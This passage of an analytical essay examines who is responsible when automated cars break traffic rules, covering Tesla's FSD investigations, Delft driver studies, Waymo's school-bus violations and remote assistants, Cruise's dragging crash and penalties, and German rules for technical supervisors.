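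A driver who selects Assertive expresses a tactical preference, but Tesla defines what the setting means. The driver does not set the gap in metres or decide how slow the car ahead must be before a lane change is worthwhile. The setting also affects other road users.

Choosing a more assertive style to save time also leaves the driver less time to correct the software. Suppose, with invented figures, that the cautious style follows two seconds behind the car in front and the assertive style one second. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the gaps are 60 and 30 metres. The car in front brakes hard and the software fails to respond. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react, and then brakes equally hard, avoids a collision in the cautious style but not in the assertive one.

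On Veluwenkamp's view, tracking concerns the facts that justify a manoeuvre, so a menu of styles improves it much less than it would if tracking meant following the driver's own wishes. A cyclist needs the same room whether the driver behind has chosen Chill or Assertive. Designers can reasonably let drivers choose how often to change lanes on an empty motorway, but they need to keep the same minimum protection for other people in every style. The rolling-stop recall supports this division of responsibility, because NHTSA treated the function as the manufacturer's defect even though the driver had to enable it.

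### Red lights and opposing lanes

In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by cars using Full Self-Driving, by then labelled "Supervised". It covers an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the document that opened the case, lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes or fires. Twenty-three people were reportedly injured and nobody was killed. The table shows the main allegations. Some reports appear in more than one row. The crash reports are those that companies must file under a standing federal order.

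| Alleged behaviour | Complaints | Crash reports | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running or failing to wait at a red light | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entering an opposing lane or turning the wrong way | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Going straight from a turn lane, or turning from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |

Fifty-eight incidents among nearly three million vehicles don't show how common the behaviour is, because owners don't have to report incidents and the document gives no mileage. But several occurred at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested to the agency that the fault might be repeatable. Tesla has since acted to fix the problem there.

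By 3 December 2025, when NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions, complaints had risen from 44 to 62. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), the agency asked for a timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. Tesla had to include how the software classified the traffic signal, what manoeuvre it planned and what warnings it gave. This should help to separate perception failures, where the car mistakes a red light for a green one, from planning failures, where it recognises the red light and still moves off. The regulator could read the conditions under which a car would make an illegal rolling stop, but it still has to find out why cars ran red lights.

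The case was then still a preliminary evaluation. A separate NHTSA investigation, into how Full Self-Driving performs in poor visibility, has moved to the next stage, an engineering analysis. In October 2026 the agency began assessing a petition alleging that Tesla's Robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) puts the fleet at about 1,000 vehicles and lists four incidents, none of them a crash. The agency has not yet decided whether to grant the petition.

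### A fully responsible driver with three seconds to act

NHTSA says a driver using the supervised system "remains fully responsible at all times", including for obeying traffic law. But the agency is investigating whether the software's unexpected actions "forestall the driver's supervision". In some reported cases, the car changed into an opposing lane with little notice. In others, it stopped at a red light and then drove into the junction.

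If a car waiting at a red light accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, after three seconds it has travelled 9 metres and may be in the path of crossing traffic. The driver has to notice the movement, realise that the light is still red, and brake. An attentive driver can do this, but the car had stopped correctly a moment earlier, which gave the driver good reason to relax. NHTSA asked Tesla to assess, for each crash, whether an attentive driver could have intervened. This matters because it is hard to defend holding a driver fully responsible for a crash in which even an attentive driver could not have intervened.

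In August 2025, two months before the investigation opened, an American jury decided a related case, *Benavides v. Tesla*. In 2019, a Model S using Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system, had driven through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. The driver, George McGee, was reaching for his dropped phone with his foot on the accelerator. The jury assigned 67 per cent of the fault to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla. It made Tesla liable for a third of the compensation and for $200 million in punitive damages, about $243 million in all.

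Dividing fault seems closer to the facts of supervised driving than naming one responsible person. McGee, much like the safety driver in Tempe, had looked away and could have braked, but the jury still held Tesla partly responsible. A percentage of fault combines what each party could have done with how badly the jury thought each had behaved, so it is not a measure of control.

### What Tesla drivers told interviewers

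Whether drivers can supervise also depends on how they use the software from day to day. Researchers at Delft interviewed 103 people with access to FSD Beta over Zoom, for an average of 78 minutes each. They recruited most of them from Tesla groups on social media. Two later analyses used 99 of the interviews to examine meaningful human control.

In *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024) searched the transcripts for remarks about braking, accelerating, lane changing and lane keeping near words about safety or trust. They then judged whether the car had done what the driver expected and, if it had, counted it as tracking the driver's reasons. The table shows their counts summed across the four tasks.

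| How the driver felt | Car did what the driver expected | Car did not |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 41 | 13 |
| Unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trusting | 22 | 2 |
| Lacking trust | 1 | 9 |

Drivers never described feeling unsafe when the car had behaved as they expected. This finding is weaker than it looks, because the researchers judged both how safe drivers felt and whether the car met their expectations from the same remarks, and someone explaining why a car felt unsafe will usually describe it doing something unwelcome. The 13 cases in the first row are more informative. One driver felt safe despite sudden braking because he kept a foot on the accelerator to override it. Another admired the car for picking lanes that seemed wrong but turned out to be faster. Feeling safe is therefore weak evidence that a system is tracking even the driver's own reasons.

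The analysis by Suryana and colleagues is even weaker evidence that the car tracks the reasons of anyone other than the driver. It counts a reason as tracked when the car meets the driver's expectations, so a car that rolled through a stop sign would count as tracking the driver's reasons if the driver wanted it to roll through. Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that they left out other road users and manufacturers.

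The second analysis, in Suryana's dissertation, also examined tracing. Tesla had warned FSD Beta users that the software "may do the wrong thing at the worst time" and told them to keep their hands on the wheel, stay alert and be ready to act. Suryana used these instructions to assess whether drivers knew their task, could perform it and accepted responsibility for it.

Thirty-nine drivers mentioned keeping both hands on the wheel and 13 mentioned using one. Many said their behaviour depended on the software, including 28 who said this about their readiness to take corrective action. They watched FSD Beta closely in towns because they expected it to make mistakes, but relaxed with Autopilot on motorways. Some rested a hand on the wheel or jiggled it occasionally, mainly to stop the car's reminders. One driver described a car that stayed in a turn lane and "blew right through", one of the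 behaviours that NHTSA later began to investigate.

Nineteen drivers explicitly accepted responsibility for the car, and one expected to "lose in court" if he blamed Autopilot. But accepting responsibility did not keep drivers attentive, and the better the software performed, the less prepared they were for its failures. Suryana concludes that Tesla's systems do not fully satisfy the conditions for meaningful human control.

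The counts record only what participants happened to mention, so they don't show what percentage of drivers follow the rules. The participants were Tesla enthusiasts describing their own behaviour, and if anything, people in such an interview probably understate how often they look away. Suryana also notes that the study did not check agreement between coders.

### Sharing the steering wheel in a simulator

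In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control over Partially Automated Driving*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) compared what drivers felt with what they did. They put 24 drivers aged 23 to 36 in a simulator with a virtual-reality headset and a steering wheel that could push back. The car travelled at a fixed 50 km/h on a two-lane road and had to overtake nine slower vehicles while others approached in the opposite lane. The participants could steer but not brake.

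The researchers compared two ways of dividing the steering. In shared control, the driver and the software both apply force to the wheel continuously, and the car follows the combined force. In traded control, the software steers until the driver pushes with more than 0.2 newton-metres, then gives up the wheel completely. It starts to take over again once the driver has stopped pushing for a second. Each participant drove once manually and four times in each automated mode. In every automated drive, the software steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, as if it had not detected them, and only the driver could prevent a collision.

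Drivers reacted 1.33 standard deviations faster in shared control than in traded control. They also intervened more often, used less peak force and kept a longer time to collision with the motorcyclist. The difference in reaction time may be partly due to measurement, because the researchers measured it up to when the driver began to push against the software in shared control, but up to when the software lost its authority in traded control. They also counted interventions differently in the two modes.

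After each automated drive, participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10, including ones about whether they had sufficient control, whether the car understood their intentions and whether they felt responsible. They gave shared control higher scores for control, understanding the car and working together. The dissertation presents these results as findings, but George and colleagues treat them as exploratory because they had made no predictions about them and did not correct for multiple comparisons.

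The researchers predicted 15 links between behaviour and ratings and confirmed only one: the more the driver and the software pushed against each other, the less the driver felt understood. A second link was statistically significant but the opposite of what they had predicted, with drivers who reacted later reporting more control. A driver's sense of control may therefore be a poor guide to how much control they have.

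Participants rated their responsibility as high in both modes, with no clear difference between the two. Neither the number of interventions nor how far the driver moved the car from its planned path predicted these ratings. Before starting, participants had been told to intervene when the car behaved unsafely. George and colleagues suggest that telling people they are responsible was enough to make them feel responsible, even where the system limited their ability to act on it. Tesla's warnings to its customers could have the same effect.

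Suryana concludes more broadly that tracing cannot be inferred from behaviour alone. This follows from the tracing condition itself, which concerns what a person understands and what responsibility they can recognise. Two drivers might brake at the same instant, one because she knows that the software sometimes misses motorcycles and the other because he is startled, and their steering and braking records could be identical. The experiment's failure to find a link can't prove the conclusion, because it had only 24 participants, mostly from one university.

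The logs that NHTSA requested from Tesla have the same limit. They can show when a car entered a junction on red, whether it warned the driver and how quickly the driver braked, but not whether the driver knew that the car might move off before the light changed. To find that out, investigators would have to ask the driver and check what Tesla had told its customers about that fault.

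## Driverless taxis that break traffic rules: Waymo and Cruise

When Uber's test car and Tesla customers' cars made mistakes, the person at the wheel had a duty to correct them. A driverless taxi carries only passengers, or is empty. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, writes the driving software, owns the cars, runs the service and provides the remote staff whom a car can ask for help. Waymo is therefore the obvious party to hold responsible, but that doesn't show which of its decisions caused a violation. The software's priorities, the decision to keep operating and a remote worker's answer all contributed to Waymo's violations involving school buses.

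### How the taxis passed stopped school buses

An American school bus flashes red lights and extends a stop sign on an arm while children get on or off, and passing it is illegal in every state. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo taxi in Atlanta came out of a side street and approached the right-hand side of a stopped school bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the taxi stopped, then steered round the front of the bus and drove off along its left side, passing close to students who were getting off and then passing the stop arm.

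NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of this one incident, which it had learned of from a media report. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought there had probably been other such incidents. The school district in Austin, Texas, had cameras on its buses and was already collecting examples. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter from the district's lawyers dated 20 November, reports 19 violations since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. In one, a taxi drove on moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road.

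### A courtesy that outranked the stop arm

Waymo explained the cause in the recall form it submitted that December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had designed its software to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. This was reasonable, but it conflicted with the duty to stay stopped for a school bus. While a taxi was waiting for a school bus, the software could classify the taxi as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and then drive it past the flashing lights to clear the way.

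The courtesy feature already existed, but the behaviour appeared only with a software release of 20 August 2025. The release reached most of the driverless fleet in mid-September and changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software began to classify the vehicle as obstructing buses.

Both the prediction and the priorities were therefore wrong. A bus with its stop arm out is not waiting for anyone to move, and the law requires a driver to stay stopped even if the bus driver would like the road clear. The faulty priorities had probably been in the software for some time without doing harm, because the old predictions seldom or never triggered them. Engineers who tested the taxis around school buses before August might have found nothing wrong. A faulty ranking of goals can go unnoticed for months until a change elsewhere in the software exposes it.

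To remedy this, Waymo changed the software so that it no longer prioritises the courtesy over staying stopped for a school bus. In the terms of nuTonomy's rulebooks, Waymo ranked obeying the stop arm above the courtesy.

On the form, Waymo conceded that passing a stopped bus may increase the risk of a collision, but added that no collision had occurred and that the sensors that detect pedestrians kept working throughout. This defence is weak because the rule about school buses protects children whom a driver has not seen, such as one about to run out from behind the bus. Tesla's defence of rolling stops had the same weakness. The Verge's *Why Waymo is having a hard time stopping for school buses* (2026) reports that NHTSA attributed 61 deaths between 2000 and 2023 to vehicles that illegally passed school buses, and that almost half of the dead were pedestrians under 18.

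### Violations after the fix

Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October, and the company installed new software in stages between 5 and 17 November. On 24 November NHTSA asked whether Waymo would file a recall. Waymo's Safety Board decided to do so on 2 December, and the company filed the recall on 10 December for all 3,067 affected cars. Nobody had to bring in a car, because Waymo owned all of them and had already updated them, but the filing allowed the regulator to ask later whether the remedy had worked.

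The first complaints that the update had not worked were premature, because some cars were still waiting for it when the last of the 19 violations took place on 14 November, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. Austin's letter pointed out that five violations had followed a letter of 5 November in which Waymo assured the district that updates were in place. Waymo had given that assurance too early, but this did not show that the update had failed.

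Later violations are harder to excuse. On 1 December a taxi passed a bus that had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute, a district official said in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*. The district's total had reached 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. That was five more in about nine weeks, including holidays, so violations continued at less than half the earlier rate. Another occurred in Austin on 25 March 2026.

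The fault that led to the recall may not have been the only cause. Waymo linked 12 citations to it, all dated between 25 September and 14 November, but Austin alone had recorded 19 violations by then. Education Week (2026) reported that Atlanta's schools had counted nine violations since May 2025, but the faulty release did not come out until August.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the remedy was adequate. The agency said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). That could be true even if violations had become rarer, because the fault had been widespread for only about two months before the fix, and the time since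 then is much longer. The public can't check whether they had, because the total is confidential, as noted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. The query could lead to a wider recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed. The NTSB is conducting its own investigation into the Austin incidents and has not yet determined a probable cause.

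### The decision to keep driving

Austin's school district also demanded that Waymo take its taxis off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until the company could guarantee that they would obey the law. This required no new software, only a strategic decision by the fleet's managers, and Waymo declined. Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem* quotes the district's police chief as saying that the company "did not agree with our risk assessment".

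Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, accused Waymo of gambling with children's lives and said that it was not the company's gamble to make. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, told The Verge that a pause would be no great burden because it would last only 45 minutes in the morning and 45 in the afternoon, but the letter demanded a pause of more than eight hours a day, including both rush hours. Waymo would have lost much of its business in the city.

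Waymo defended itself by saying that its cars have 12 times fewer crashes involving injuries to pedestrians than human drivers do. If this is right, replacing its taxis with human drivers for eight hours a day might have injured more people than it protected. But the figure covers driving in general, so it doesn't show how the taxis compare with human drivers around stopped school buses, where the taxis had a known fault. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board reviewed how often human drivers pass school buses improperly, which is the relevant comparison, but the recall form doesn't include the numbers.

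The fines could hardly have affected the decision. Austin mails citations to the car's registered owner, in this case Waymo LLC. The tickets were for $300 each, so nineteen would come to $5,700. NHTSA warned in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) that failing to answer its questions about the buses could cost Waymo up to $27,874 a day for each violation, to a maximum of about $139 million.

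### From polite to "confidently assertive"

The school bus violations became public while Waymo was making its taxis drive less timidly. For years the taxis had let other drivers go first at stop signs and got stuck behind double-parked vans. By late 2025, people in San Francisco were describing taxis that changed lanes in a tunnel and moved off as soon as a pedestrian had cleared the bonnet. In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), Chris Ludwick, a product manager at Waymo, confirmed that the company had been trying to make them "confidently assertive".

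Ludwick's main reason for the change was that overly passive cars disrupt traffic in a busy city. He said Waymo could not have expanded in San Francisco without it. A related argument is that hesitation makes a car less predictable and may catch out drivers who expect it to take its turn. Ludwick also said that road rules can conflict. For example, a driver must not cross a double yellow line but also must not obstruct traffic. A person stuck behind a stopped delivery lorry would go round it, and Waymo's cars now do the same.

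The lorry resembles the slow cyclist in the Delft interviews, but Waymo's case for crossing the line is stronger. A cyclist only delays the traffic, whereas a parked lorry may block it until the driver finishes unloading. But this argument doesn't extend to everything the taxis have done. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, watched one make a U-turn beside a sign that prohibited it. No other rule required that turn, and no rule requires a driver to pass a school bus to get out of the bus's way.

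Some riders and neighbours like the change. One San Francisco passenger who used to avoid Waymo downtown now finds its taxis as agile as an Uber. Another resident does not want to queue behind a taxi that stops completely on an empty street, but doesn't entirely trust it to judge the risk either. Waymo says its cars are designed to make full stops. The pedestrian who saw a taxi accelerate as soon as he had passed it preferred the way the taxis drove before. As with Tesla's driving profiles, a more assertive setting gives the passenger a quicker trip and leaves people outside the car with smaller safety margins, but Waymo chooses the setting for everyone.

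The Verge links the school bus violations to more assertive driving, suggesting that Waymo's cars have picked up dangerous human habits. Cummings thinks the violations may be linked to a shift towards end-to-end learning, which can add risk in situations such as school bus stops. The recall form doesn't directly support either idea, since it attributes the violations to a change in prediction and a wrongly ranked courtesy. But that courtesy resembles Ludwick's goals, because in both cases the software treats being in somebody's way as a reason to move. A designer who strengthens that reason has to make sure it doesn't outweigh the legal duties to stay still.

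### What remote staff may suggest

A Waymo taxi in an unclear situation can contact a remote assistant, which the company once compared to phoning a friend. The assistant can answer a question about the scene, report that a lane is closed, ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, propose a path. The car "evaluates the input" and "independently remains in control of driving", according to a Waymo statement quoted in The Autopian's *A lot of the reactions to Waymo AVs using human intervention when*. Only a special US response team, which deals with crashes and the police, could move a stopped vehicle.

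About 70 assistants are on duty at any time for some 3,000 taxis, or one for every 43 cars. About half work in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the typical one-way connection delay at 150 milliseconds from the company's American centres and 250 from those abroad. A car at 35 mph travels nearly four metres in 250 milliseconds, so the delay is one good reason not to have people steer the cars from another continent.

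### The wrong answer from Michigan

At about 7:55 in the morning on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo taxi in Austin met a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of an undivided road. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the taxi was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the taxi drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended.

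Five human drivers passed the same bus, four of them before the taxi did, so Waymo can fairly say that people break this rule too. But those drivers decided for themselves, while the taxi had stopped correctly and might have kept waiting if it had received a different answer or none.

The assistant answered a question of fact and did not order the car to move; the software chose the manoeuvre. But the answer effectively decided the manoeuvre, because the bus's signals were the only reason to wait. Driverless-car companies told Senator Edward Markey that their systems would ignore dangerous advice, but his office argues that this incident casts doubt on the claim. The doubt is justified, because a car can reject a proposed path into a wall that its sensors detect, but it is much harder for it to reject the answer to a question it asked because it was uncertain about the scene.

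If the assistant wrongly says that the signals are active, the taxi loses a minute or so, but if the assistant wrongly says that they are not, the taxi may drive at a child. A designer could therefore make the software require a second opinion before it accepts a "No", or keep waiting as long as its cameras still detect something like a stop arm.

Most of the responsibility therefore seems to lie with Waymo rather than the assistant. The assistant made a serious mistake and can be asked to explain it, but Waymo wrote the question, decided what the assistant would see and let the car proceed on a one-word answer. Waymo also insists that the software stays in control, which makes it hard to blame the person who only gave advice. Unlike the technical supervisor in German law, who must approve certain manoeuvres, the assistant had no formal authority over this one. The tracing condition requires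 that someone at Waymo understood that assistants sometimes misread a scene and that the car would act on a single answer. The company had reason to consider this, since NHTSA had asked on 3 December, nearly six weeks earlier, what role remote assistance played at school buses and what criteria allowed a car to proceed.

In the opinion piece *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, Tsipursky (2026) proposes that regulators should know which actions a remote helper can authorise, how the company logs them and how quickly it can withdraw that authority. Such a rule would help here only if it treated the helper's answers, as well as instructions, as authorisation.

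### Cruise's car pulls over with a woman underneath

In San Francisco in 2023, a driverless taxi misinterpreted a crash and acted on that error, whereas the software in Austin had acted on a person's wrong answer. The taxi belonged to Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. On the evening of 2 October, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the taxi's path. The taxi braked, hit her too and stopped. It then set off again to pull over while she was trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at roughly 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

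Cruise had programmed its cars to reach a minimal-risk condition after a collision, and for many collisions that meant leaving the traffic lane. This makes sense after a scrape with another car, because a vehicle that stays in the lane may be hit from behind and can block an ambulance. San Francisco officials had also complained repeatedly about driverless taxis that stopped in the street. But if a person is in front of or under the car, it should stay still. In the recall report it filed with NHTSA in November 2023, covering 950 vehicles, Cruise explained that its software had wrongly classed the impact as a collision from the side, for which the car was programmed to pull over.

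Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired, later found that a side camera had the woman's lower legs in view from the impact until the final stop. The software detected the legs briefly but did not classify or track them. As in the Uber crash, the software failed to classify a person correctly, and its next step followed logically from that error. Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

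The engineers who wrote the pull-over instruction had a good reason for it, and the car appears to track that reason, since it tried to clear the lane. But it failed to respond to a much more important one. A safer design would have required the car to confirm that nobody was near its wheels before it moved, and to stay put if it couldn't. Cruise's recall partly addressed this by changing the software so that cars remain stationary in more kinds of collision. The drawback is that more cars will sit in the road after minor crashes.

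### Penalties for what Cruise left out

The day after the crash, Cruise's staff met state and federal officials. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated for Cruise, the staff intended to play the full video and rely on it to show what had happened. The firm said that connection problems probably prevented some officials from seeing the dragging clearly, and that the staff did not mention it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said Cruise had shown it only the footage up to the first stop. Quinn Emanuel did not find that employees had intended to deceive officials, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators.

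| Authority | Penalty | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV, October 2023 | Suspended Cruise's driverless permits | Unsafe vehicles, and misrepresenting safety information |
| California Public Utilities Commission, June 2024 | $112,500 | Withholding information about the crash |
| NHTSA, September 2024 | $1.5 million | Crash reports that left out the dragging |
| US Department of Justice, November 2024 | $500,000 | A false report intended to influence a federal investigation |

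The three fines totalled about $2.1 million, and all were for what Cruise said or failed to say, not for the manoeuvre itself. Only the DMV's suspension was based partly on the danger the cars posed. It did more damage than any of the fines because it ended the company's driverless service in its main city. Fortune reported that Cruise also paid the injured woman a settlement of between $8 million and $12 million. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business in December 2024.

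Heavy penalties for concealment make sense, because it is easier to prove that a report omitted something than that a design choice was unreasonable, and regulators can't judge a design if companies hide how it failed. But these penalties give companies much less reason to prevent a bad manoeuvre than to report it fully, since Cruise might have paid no fines if it had been frank.

### California's notices to manufacturers

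Police officers in San Bruno, California, saw a Waymo taxi make an illegal U-turn and switched on their lights. The taxi pulled over and its window rolled down. A Waymo employee apologised through a speaker and promised to look into it. The officers could do nothing more because California had no way to cite a car without a driver.

Assembly Bill 1777, a state law passed in 2024, changed this from 1 July 2026. If a driverless vehicle breaks a traffic law, an officer can now issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must report it to the DMV. The notice names the company, not a passenger or a remote assistant. The law attaches no fine to the notice, so enforcement depends on the DMV, which can limit where and how a company operates, or suspend or revoke its permit.

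This looks lenient to critics, because a person who makes an illegal U-turn pays a fine while a company worth billions receives a letter. *What happens when driverless cars break the law?*, a Popular Science feature (DeGeurin, 2026), describes human drivers and driverless cars as living in "two different legal realities". The companies point to their crash records. Waymo reports 91 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, and says that it designs its software to respect the rules of the road. Tsipursky accepts that such figures show real progress but notes that they leave out violations that do not result in a crash, such as passing a school bus.

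An ordinary fine would probably achieve little, judging by the $300 tickets in Austin. A notice could do more if the DMV acts on it, but if the DMV merely files it, the critics will be right. Unlike a human driver's illegal turn, one by a Waymo taxi may reveal a fault in thousands of cars, and a limit on the fleet would cost the company far more than a ticket.

### Blocking emergency crews

The same law deals with driverless cars that get in the way of police, fire and ambulance crews. Each car must have a device that lets emergency workers speak to the company. They can also send an electronic message marking off an area, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it.

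Police in Austin had to manage without such a system after a shooting in early 2026, when a Waymo taxi was in the way. An officer took about 30 seconds to get into the car. With help from Waymo's staff, the officer then took nearly another minute to switch off the software and drive the car into a garage. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reported that the whole episode lasted less than three minutes, by Waymo's account. In July, NHTSA warned of a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency crews.

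California has since introduced a rule that will fine robotaxi companies whose vehicles block first responders for more than 30 minutes, according to *California Will Fine Robotaxi Companies If Their Vehicles Block First Responders* (Moon, 2026). Unlike the notices, the rule imposes a fine for the obstruction itself. But 30 minutes is a long time in an emergency. The taxi in Austin took an officer away from a shooting for three minutes, so Waymo would have owed nothing under the same threshold.

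## German law: a human approves the exceptional manoeuvre

Waymo's remote assistants only advise its taxis. In Germany, a driverless vehicle that can continue only by breaking a traffic rule must stop and wait for a qualified person, called the technical supervisor, to approve a manoeuvre.

The German parliament created this role in 2021, when it added sections 1d to 1l to the Road Traffic Act. These sections allow level 4 vehicles to drive in approved operating areas. Companies could already test driverless vehicles, and the federal government wanted to move on to regular service so that society could benefit from the technology (Bundesregierung, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*). An implementing regulation, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung*, sets out the details (Bundesministerium für Digitales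 und Verkehr, 2022).

### Human life first, and no ranking of people

*Autonomes Fahren* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service, lists what the Act requires of the software. It must obey traffic law by itself and have a system for avoiding accidents. If the vehicle cannot avoid damaging one legally protected interest or another, the software must weigh those interests and give the highest priority to protecting human life. If every option endangers somebody's life, it must not weight people by personal characteristics. A vehicle must therefore hit a parked car rather than kill a pedestrian, and it may not choose between two pedestrians by age. The list does not mention the passengers' time or comfort.

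Both rules are closely based on the 20 guidelines published in 2017 by the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, a group of experts appointed by the federal transport minister. According to a summary by iMOVE, an Australian transport research centre, the commission put human life first and ruled out any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.

The commission went further than the Act on other points. It said that a vehicle should damage property rather than injure people, whereas the Act names only the top priority and leaves the rest to be weighed. A designer can reasonably infer that a broken leg matters more than a dented door, but the Act doesn't state this. Engineering News' *What's right and what's wrong in a world where machines drive us* reports that the commission also thought general programming to reduce the number of injuries could be justifiable.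 The Act doesn't mention numbers, so it doesn't specify what a vehicle should do if it must hit either one person or three. It also omits the commission's guideline that those who create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who have no part in them. That guideline would presumably stop a car from swerving onto the pavement to save its passengers.

The Act also does not make clear what counts as a personal characteristic. The Munich planner, for example, can discount the risk to somebody who caused the danger. The commission's examples suggest that this is allowed, because they concern what people are like, not what they have done.

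A planner rarely knows for certain what harm a manoeuvre will cause, so it compares probabilities. Applied as a strict priority order, the rule would stop a vehicle from swerving round a dog if that added any risk to a person. The regulation instead requires the vehicle to weigh the risks to all the interests affected, using the state of the art, and to choose a suitable manoeuvre. It sets no threshold below which a risk to life can be ignored, so the designer has to set one.

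The regulation does set one number that a designer would otherwise choose. When predicting what others will do, the software must assume that moving vehicles can brake at up to 10 metres per second squared. A car braking that hard from 50 km/h stops in just under 10 metres. A driverless vehicle travelling at the same speed, which reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared, needs nearly 21 metres, so it must follow at least 11 metres behind to be sure of stopping in time.

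These rules also depend on the software being able to tell a person from an object. Drawing on work on vehicle approvals, Fischer (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, reported that doing this reliably still takes great technical effort. Fischer suggested allowing approaches that depend on speed, presumably because a slow shuttle can stop for anything in its way. A rule that puts people first would not have helped Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, because Uber's software never recognised her as a pedestrian.

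### What happens at a blocked lane

Suppose a driverless taxi comes up behind a lorry that has broken down in its lane. A solid line separates the taxi from the opposite lane, which is clear. A Waymo taxi might drive round the lorry by itself, but in Germany a human has to approve the manoeuvre, and the process has five steps.

1. The software recognises that it can continue only by breaking traffic law. It stops in the safest place it can and switches on the hazard lights. This is the minimal-risk condition.
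2. It proposes possible manoeuvres to the technical supervisor, such as crossing the line by two metres for the length of the lorry, and sends data for judging the situation.
3. The supervisor assesses the proposal. Under section 1f of the Act, the supervisor may release the manoeuvre only if the data are good enough to judge it and it does not endanger traffic.
4. If the supervisor releases the manoeuvre, the vehicle carries it out itself. The supervisor does not steer. (A separate regulation has allowed remote driving since 2025.)
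5. If the supervisor specifies a manoeuvre, the vehicle must check it. Should it endanger anyone, the vehicle must refuse and return to the minimal-risk condition.

Passengers can stop the vehicle at any time, but they can't approve an exceptional manoeuvre, such as crossing the line.

Unlike the Waymo assistant who answered a question about the school bus, the German supervisor approves the manoeuvre itself and knows that the vehicle will break a rule. But a supervisor can misread a picture as easily as an assistant can, and the check in step 5 covers only the people the sensors detected.

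Under step 1, in the wording Fischer quotes, the vehicle must stop and request approval when continuing "would be possible only" by violating traffic law. In the scenario that divided the Delft experts, a taxi is behind a slow cyclist. The taxi can continue lawfully at the cyclist's speed, so under German law it has no grounds to request approval and must stay behind.

A lorry that is unloading falls between the two cases. If it leaves in ten minutes, the taxi can then continue lawfully. The Act doesn't specify how long the software should wait before it treats the lane as blocked. The designer probably has to decide this, and the decision affects how often supervisors have to consider breaking the law.

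Once the vehicle has stopped, the regulation requires the supervisor to investigate why it stopped and whether it needed to, and to document the result, before ending the minimal-risk condition. But if a stationary vehicle endangers or obstructs traffic, it must leave the road immediately, and the supervisor can investigate afterwards. The industry association Bitkom objects to this duty in *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026). Clearing the road immediately makes sense for a taxi that is blocking a tram, but it can also be dangerous. Cruise's car dragged a woman along the road because it cleared the lane before anybody had checked what was underneath it.

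### Who must do what

The vehicle's keeper (*Halter*) is whoever runs it on their own account. For a robotaxi, this is normally the fleet company. The table lists the main duties under the Act and the regulation.

| Party | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Analyse hazards, compile test scenarios and prove to the federal authority that the vehicle is safe; protect it against hacking; write the operating manual |
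| Keeper | Define the operating area and apply for its approval; make a test drive and check the vehicle every day; carry out a full inspection every 90 days; appoint and equip a technical supervisor |
| Technical supervisor | Assess and release manoeuvres; switch off the automated driving when necessary; investigate why a vehicle stopped |
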